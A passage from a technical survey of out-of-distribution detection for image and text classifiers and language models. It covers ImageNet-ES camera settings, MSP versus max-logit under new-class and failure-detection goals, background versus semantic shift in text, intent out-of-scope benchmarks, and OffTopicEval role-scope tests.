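- **Aperture**, the width of the lens opening. Wide openings let in more light but keep less of the scene in focus.

The camera photographed each of the 1,000 test pictures with 27 combinations of settings, using three values of each setting, under two lighting conditions, for a total of 54,000 photographs. It also took five shots of each picture on automatic exposure in each lighting condition. Including a larger validation set, the ImageNet-ES dataset has 202,000 images. Three people checked that the photographs matched the originals.

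Accuracy varied widely with the settings:

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Mean of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Under the model-specific definition, a detector should flag about 68% of the automatic exposures for ResNet-50 but only 16% of them for DINOv2.

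Baek and colleagues compared two ways of labelling these images, with EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier. The first gives the whole dataset one label, either ID or OOD. Neither label worked well, because the images' scores were spread across the whole range between those of ordinary photographs and those of textures. The second labels each image separately, using Averly and Chao's definition. With these labels, MSP separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones fairly clearly, but ViM's scores for the two groups still overlapped heavily.

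They also compared average scores with accuracy for each of the 54 combinations of settings and lighting. With MSP and ODIN, images usually scored as more familiar under settings where the classifier was more accurate. The relationship was weaker for ASH, ReAct and ViM. Under the worst settings, where accuracy was close to zero, ViM accepted many misclassified images. But ViM was the best of the five scores on five ordinary sets of new classes. They suspect that years of work on new classes have made detectors worse at handling changed images.

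Some of the photographs that a model classified best looked so pale that people had trouble recognising the object, and some that it classified worst were easy for people. This is a problem for the usual definition of covariate shift, which depends on whether a person would still give the image the same label. The model-specific definition avoids the problem because it takes the correct label from the original picture.

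A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. The successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs under six lighting conditions. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which describes both datasets, says the camera photographed printed pictures this time. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet-50 was correct on only 17.6% of the automatic exposures and 12.0% of the manual ones on average. Automatic exposure was therefore better than a random manual setting for prints but worse for the screen, so its poor result on the first dataset probably has something to do with photographing a screen.

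The same paper uses scores to choose camera settings. The camera takes 27 photographs of a scene, and the system keeps the one with the best score. On ImageNet-ES, a ResNet-18 was correct on 39.2% of automatic exposures. Choosing by MSP raised this to 73.8%, and choosing by ViM raised it to 53.4%. Baek and colleagues attribute the gap to OOD scores being designed for new classes and less effective at identifying covariate shift. That explanation is hard to reconcile with *ImageNet-OOD*, where ViM was more sensitive than MSP to changes of appearance. ViM may well detect that a photograph has changed without indicating whether the change leads to a wrong answer. Techapanurak and Okatani found the same problem with the Mahalanobis score when they used it to predict error rates.

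### How the largest logit wins one test and loses the other

*ImageNet-OOD* reports results for both goals, with the same scores, images and networks. With ordinary ImageNet photographs as the known images, the AUROC was:

| Goal | MSP | Largest logit (Max-Logit) |
|---|---|---|
| New-class detection | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| Failure detection | 86.9% | 84.1% |

The reversal is surprising at first, because both tests require the detector to flag every image of a new class. The tests differ only in how they treat known objects that the classifier misnames. New-class detection requires the detector to accept them, and failure detection requires it to flag them. *ImageNet-OOD* gives a separate AUROC for each pair of groups:

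| Should look familiar | Should look unusual | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly named known images | New classes | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misnamed known images | New classes | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly named known images | Misnamed known images | 86.4% | 77.7% |

The AUROC for new-class detection is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. With an accuracy of about 78%, MSP gets

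0.78 × 86.9% + 0.22 × 54.7% = 79.8%

and the largest logit gets 80.9%, close to the reported figure. Its advantage comes entirely from the second row, where it scores misnamed photographs as more familiar than MSP does.

Failure detection averages the first and third rows. There are 31,807 images of new classes and about 11,000 misnamed photographs, so MSP gets

0.74 × 86.9% + 0.26 × 86.4% = 86.8%

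and the largest logit gets 84.1%. The habit that helped it in the first test now counts against it.

When the aim is to test detection of new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest excluding images from known classes that the classifier mislabels. That leaves only the first row, where the two scores are almost equal. On this evidence, neither score is clearly better at recognising new classes, but MSP is clearly better at recognising the classifier's mistakes.

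The choice of goal matters even more for changed images. With ImageNet-R as the known images, MSP's AUROC is 48.0% for new-class detection and 76.1% for failure detection. MSP has the highest AUROC for failure detection in all five of the paper's comparisons, but it still flags many images that the model classified correctly. At a threshold that flags 75% of the images from new classes, it also flags 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs, 41.9% of the correctly classified renditions and 53.6% of the correctly classified damaged images. At the same detection rate, ViM flags 68.8% of these renditions and 85.3% of these damaged images.

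### Changing labels and lucky guesses

Failure detection suits a system whose operators mainly want to avoid wrong answers. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts this goal and objects that ordinary OOD detection "blindly accepts" misclassified images of known classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) likewise argues that a detector should flag changed images on which the model is unreliable, but acknowledges that no universal boundary separates them from changed images the model should handle.

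The model-specific definition gives each model its own boundary. Retraining a classifier changes which images its detector should flag, so a benchmark can't publish a fixed list. AUROC also can't fairly compare detectors on different classifiers, because each classifier fails on its own set of images. In the extreme, if a classifier always predicts "dog", every dog counts as in-distribution and every cat should be flagged. AURC would penalise this classifier for its errors, but the odd labels would remain.

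Lucky guesses are a problem even with a single model. Suppose 100 photographs of dogs and cats are too dark to show anything, and the classifier labels half of them correctly by chance. The definition requires the detector to accept those 50 and flag the other 50, although nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A sensible detector would flag all 100, and 50 of those flags would count as false alarms. The problem is much smaller with 1,000 classes, where a random guess is right one time in a thousand.

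Luck may also affect the camera experiments. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-ES is 92.4% if a scene counts as correct whenever the model correctly classifies a photograph taken with at least one of the 27 camera settings. Its accuracy on the original pictures is 86.0%. Baek and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of how much camera control could achieve. But a model that guessed at random among 200 classes would be right at least once in 27 independent tries about 13% of the time. A real model's answers to similar photographs aren't independent, so it is hard to tell how much of the 92.4% is luck.

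One could instead label an image by how reliable the model is on images like it, much as Gutbrod and colleagues do for medical scans. This removes the effect of luck, but someone then has to decide which images are alike and how much reliability is enough.

The definition also doesn't remove contamination. Averly and Chao count every image in their new-class sets as an error, including those in SSB-hard and the filtered Places photographs. If the classifier correctly names a known object in one of these images, the detector must still flag the image.

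### Finding new classes is a different task

Supporters of new-class detection can reply that they are not trying to catch every mistake. *ImageNet-OOD* defends the older goal of detecting new classes as useful for collecting data and for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning new classes after its initial training. For these purposes, an image of a known class is unwanted even if the model misclassified it.

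Suppose an app for naturalists receives 1,000 photographs, ten of which show species it wasn't trained on, and it misnames 20% of the other 990. A perfect failure detector flags 208 photographs, of which only ten (about 5%) show new species. A perfect new-class detector flags just those ten but misses the 198 misnamed photographs. The first detector is better for a user who wants reliable names, and the second for a biologist looking for new species.

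Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, similarly distinguish doubt about which known label is right from doubt about whether any of them is. A blurred image of an animal that could be a dog or a cat causes only the first kind. In their view, scores such as MSP measure this first kind, so the scores wrongly flag ambiguous images of known classes and miss objects from new classes that the classifier labels confidently.

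Scores based on internal features do not necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Failure detection has the same difficulty, since a dog classified as a cat is also an error. But the overall failure-detection score can hide the problem, because it averages these dogs with ordinary mistakes that are easier to detect.

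## Topic, style and unknown intent in text

Both kinds of shift also occur in text classification. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may receive a restaurant review (covariate shift), and a banking assistant may get a request its developers never planned for (semantic shift). Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, adapted the distinction to language and found that which type of detector works better depends on the kind of shift.

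### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues describe a text x by two sets of features. The semantic features φ_s(x), such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review, help to predict the label. The background features φ_b(x), such as "movie" or "book", are equally common under every label. They assume that the two sets are independent:

p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) p(φ_b(x))

Background shift, which corresponds to covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of the background features φ_b, as when book reviews replace film reviews. Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features φ_s, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Neither category covers texts meant for a different task, because users usually know what a system is for.

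They compare two families of detector. Calibration methods, here MSP, rely on the classifier's confidence. Density estimation methods model the training texts and flag improbable ones, here by their perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on the ID texts. If the model gives the T words of a text the probabilities p_1, ..., p_T, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

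A text of three words with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, and less predictable words raise it.

Bayes's rule suggests how classifier confidence and perplexity will differ. The probability of a label is proportional to p(φ_b | y) p(φ_s | y) p(y). The background factor, p(φ_b | y), is the same for every label, so it cancels. A perfect classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on the background, while perplexity depends on every word.

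The experiments use 14 pairs of datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB whole film reviews, and Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second. The AUROC was:

| ID texts | OOD texts | Shift | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
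| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SST-2 | IMDB / Yelp | background | 66.2% / 57.5% | 97.9% / 98.7% |
| IMDB | SST-2 / Yelp | background | 82.6% / 67.1% | 96.9% / 77.9% |
| Yelp | SST-2 / IMDB | background | 85.9% / 61.8% | 98.9% / 86.6% |
| SNLI | RTE / MNLI | background | 78.7% / 75.6% | 94.6% / 96.7% |
| RTE | SNLI / MNLI | background | 45.1% / 55.5% | 81.2% / 81.4% |
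| MNLI | SNLI / RTE | background | 56.1% / 76.5% | 75.7% / 68.0% |

MSP is better at flagging out-of-distribution text on both semantic pairs, and perplexity is better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. But the classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% on its own test data, so there was little reason to flag them. If a detector should accept known labels in any style, as in the full-spectrum benchmarks, MSP's 57.5% is a better result than perplexity's 98.7%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the classifier may be more useful than detection in such cases.

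Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, define OOD text differently. They do not count SST-2 and IMDB as OOD to each other, because both have the labels "positive" and "negative". Their OOD texts come from other tasks, the case that Arora and colleagues exclude as unrealistic, and their best method detected these texts with an average AUROC of 99.5%. When they instead withheld one class from a dataset, no method reached 80%.

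### One restaurant review, three lists of labels

Suppose three classifiers receive the sentence "The noodles arrived cold and the waiter ignored us."

| Trained on | Label set | Correct label | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | positive, negative | negative | background |
| News headlines | politics, sport, technology | none | semantic |
| News headlines | politics, sport, food | food | background |

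The first classifier can still label the sentence correctly, because the sentence is a complaint and "negative" is one of its classes. The second has no correct class for it. The third was trained on the topic, but only in headlines. Ahmed and Courville's point that the task determines what is semantic therefore applies to text too.

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, provide real numbers for the first two cases, because they used the same Yelp collection in both roles. KNN here measures the distance to nearby training texts. The AUROC for flagging Yelp reviews was:

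| Classifier | Yelp reviews are | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | a new class | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Sentiment, trained on IMDB | known classes | 76.0% | 74.9% | 97.5% |
| Sentiment, trained on SST-2 | known classes | 75.7% | 75.0% | 87.8% |

Baran and colleagues recommend KNN, which scores highest in every row. The energy score is better for someone who wants only new classes flagged, because it flags the reviews readily for the news classifier and much less readily for the other two classifiers.

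### Does the pattern from images carry over?

On ImageNet, scores based on raw logits improved on MSP mainly by detecting changes in appearance. Baran and colleagues found the opposite. The energy score beat MSP by 1.2 to 5.1 points in six tests with new discussion topics, such as politics for a classifier trained on computer topics, but never beat it in six tests with background shift.

The number of classes may explain this better than any feature of the language. All six background tests used classifiers with two labels, while the topic classifiers had four or five. If a two-class network gives its labels opposite logits, z and −z, both MSP and the energy score depend only on the absolute value of z, so they rank all texts identically. The two scores were indeed within about a point of each other in every background test.

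Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, offer cleaner evidence that a detector can notice one shift and miss the other. They measured Mahalanobis distances in RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier:

| Test | Shift | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB against SST-2 | background | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| News, known against withheld topics | semantic | 55.0% | 87.7% |

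Without fine-tuning, the features separate two collections of film reviews almost perfectly but barely separate news topics. Fine-tuning makes the topics easier to separate but the review collections harder. The paper's title calls pretrained models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection, which is accurate only for changes of domain.

### Requests an assistant cannot handle

A voice or chat assistant usually first assigns each request to an intent, such as "pay bill" or "report fraud". A request is out of scope if it fits none of the assistant's intents. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues collected such requests in the CLINC dataset and found that every method they tried struggled with them (*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, 2019).

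Most of these requests are far from any particular assistant's subject. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found only four related to banking. They therefore withheld five of CLINC's 15 banking intents that resembled the rest. With five training examples per known intent, RoBERTa detected 97.0% of the general out-of-scope requests but only 78.4% of those with the withheld banking intents.

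The model often confused questions about when a bill is due with questions about its balance. Shared words such as "bill" were not the only cause. After the researchers hid the most common shared words in a question about when to pay a water bill, the model still predicted "bill balance" with 84% confidence.

Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, present a library that trains text classifiers automatically, and grade unknown requests by four distances:

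- **Close:** withheld intents from the same scenario as a known one.
- **Mid:** withheld intents from other scenarios in the same dataset.
- **Far:** requests from another dataset.
- **Very far:** computer-generated gibberish.

A banking assistant could receive all four: an unsupported card request, a loan question, a request to play music, and "xqv brelt oomp".

The evaluation uses only the last three, in equal shares. It withholds a random fifth of the intents and calls them all "mid", although some may share a scenario with known intents. The results are also pooled, so they do not show whether nearer requests were harder. The F1 score for unknown requests was:

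| Dataset | No unknown examples in training | With unknown examples |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| HWU64 | 37.8% | 27.6% |
| MASSIVE | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| SNIPS | 76.1% | 78.2% |

Training on labelled unknown requests made detection worse on three of the four datasets. The low scores on the first three partly reflect the makeup of the test, which contains about as many unknown requests as requests for one large intent. Suppose there are 60 known intents with 40 requests each, plus 40 unknown requests. A detector that catches all 40 but also flags 4% of the known requests raises 96 false alarms, and its F1 is 80/176, or 45%. With six known intents, the same detector raises about ten false alarms and its F1 is 89%. SNIPS has only seven intents, so its higher score does not necessarily mean that its unknown requests are easier to detect.

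The gibberish test also favors the detectors, because the library sets its detection threshold with gibberish of the same general kind. Baran and colleagues, whose grading Arshinov and colleagues cite, do report results by distance. MSP's AUROC was about 74% for withheld news topics and 75% for tweets (near), 84% to 97% for reviews (far), and 95% for texts in other languages ("distinct"). But nonsense can be hard to detect when its words are familiar. When they built headlines from random words of a known topic, MSP scored 59.0% and KNN 67.6%.

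Two newer benchmarks define nearness by how they choose the classes. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) splits one dataset by class for its near tests and uses other datasets for its far tests, and finds the near tests much harder. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), which studies collections of linked texts, uses a language model to choose withheld classes that are either similar or dissimilar to the remaining ones. Unlike OpenOOD's sorting for ImageNet, this method does not rely on detectors' scores, but the grading depends on the language model's similarity judgments.

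### When the style changes the answer

Background and semantic features are harder to separate in text than object and style are in a picture. A dog is still recognizable as a dog in a sketch, but the word "cold" is negative when it describes soup and positive when it describes beer. Because the implication of a semantic word can depend on the background, the assumption that the two are independent fails. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the two sets of features as separate for simplicity. Tamang and colleagues mention slang that turns a negative word into a positive one, so that a new style reverses the correct label.

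One of Arora and colleagues' harder tests uses IMDB reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. They count this as semantic shift because the informative words have changed, but every edited review is still either positive or negative, so a definition based on the label set would count them all as in-distribution. MSP had an AUROC of 63.7% and perplexity had 53.5%, and a detector would not be expected to score any higher under the label-set definition.

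Perplexity can also make repetitive text look in-distribution, whatever its meaning, because language models predict repetition easily. When the test texts were sentence pairs that differed mainly by an antonym, perplexity's AUROC fell to 4.5%, so it almost always ranked them as more ordinary than the training data.

Background shift is not always as harmless as it was for the restaurant reviews. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests classifiers that label text "human" or "machine" on subjects they were not trained on. A standard classifier labelled 60.4% of 5,000 human-written texts from ten such domains as machine-written with at least 95% confidence. The labels were the same as in training, but the evidence used to assign them had changed. Because the classifier was so confident, MSP would accept most of these mistakes.

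### Models without a list of labels

A general language model can answer open questions, so it has no fixed set of labels that a request could fall outside. Even when a task supplies a set, the model may write labels that aren't in it. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) trained language models to write topic labels from a fixed list. The largest model wrote labels that weren't on the list for 100 of 39,172 texts, including plausible ones such as "shipping-issue". An ordinary classifier can only choose labels from its list.

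Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing label set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) uses the source of the text. For a model trained to summarise BBC articles, articles from other news publishers are near-OOD, and text from forums and chats is far-OOD. Neither group contains a new class, so both would count as background shift for a classifier. The paper's best score detected both groups almost perfectly, while the perplexity of the model's own summaries had an AUROC of only 42.4% for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

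In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count a set of problems as OOD if it exceeds the base model's abilities, because they could not be sure what their models had seen in pretraining. As with Averly and Chao's definition for images, the same problems can therefore be OOD for one model and in-distribution for a stronger one.

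Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, also find OOD data hard to define for models trained on so much text. To get a clear case, they trained a small model on stories without typing errors and then introduced errors. They also put errors into 5% of the words in exam questions for larger models. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The correct answers stayed the same, so this is covariate shift in the sense used for images. But the larger models were surely trained on text with many typing errors, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show that such errors were new to them.

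Instructions can also supply the boundary, much as a list of class names does for CLIP. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave language models 21 different roles, each with a description of what to answer and what to refuse. An algebra question is in-distribution for a mathematics tutor and OOD for an assistant that schedules medical appointments, even if the same model plays both roles. The results on English questions included:

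| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% |

Qwen's strong result comes from an easy test. The off-topic questions are multiple-choice exam questions, while the permitted ones are ordinary questions about the assistant's work, so the two groups differ in format as well as topic. When Lei and colleagues reworded the off-topic questions to resemble permitted ones, Qwen refused only 28.7% of them. The researchers also kept a permitted question only if all three annotators agreed that it was within the assistant's role. This makes the labels reliable but removes borderline requests, such as a patient asking the scheduling assistant whether a symptom can wait until the next free appointment.
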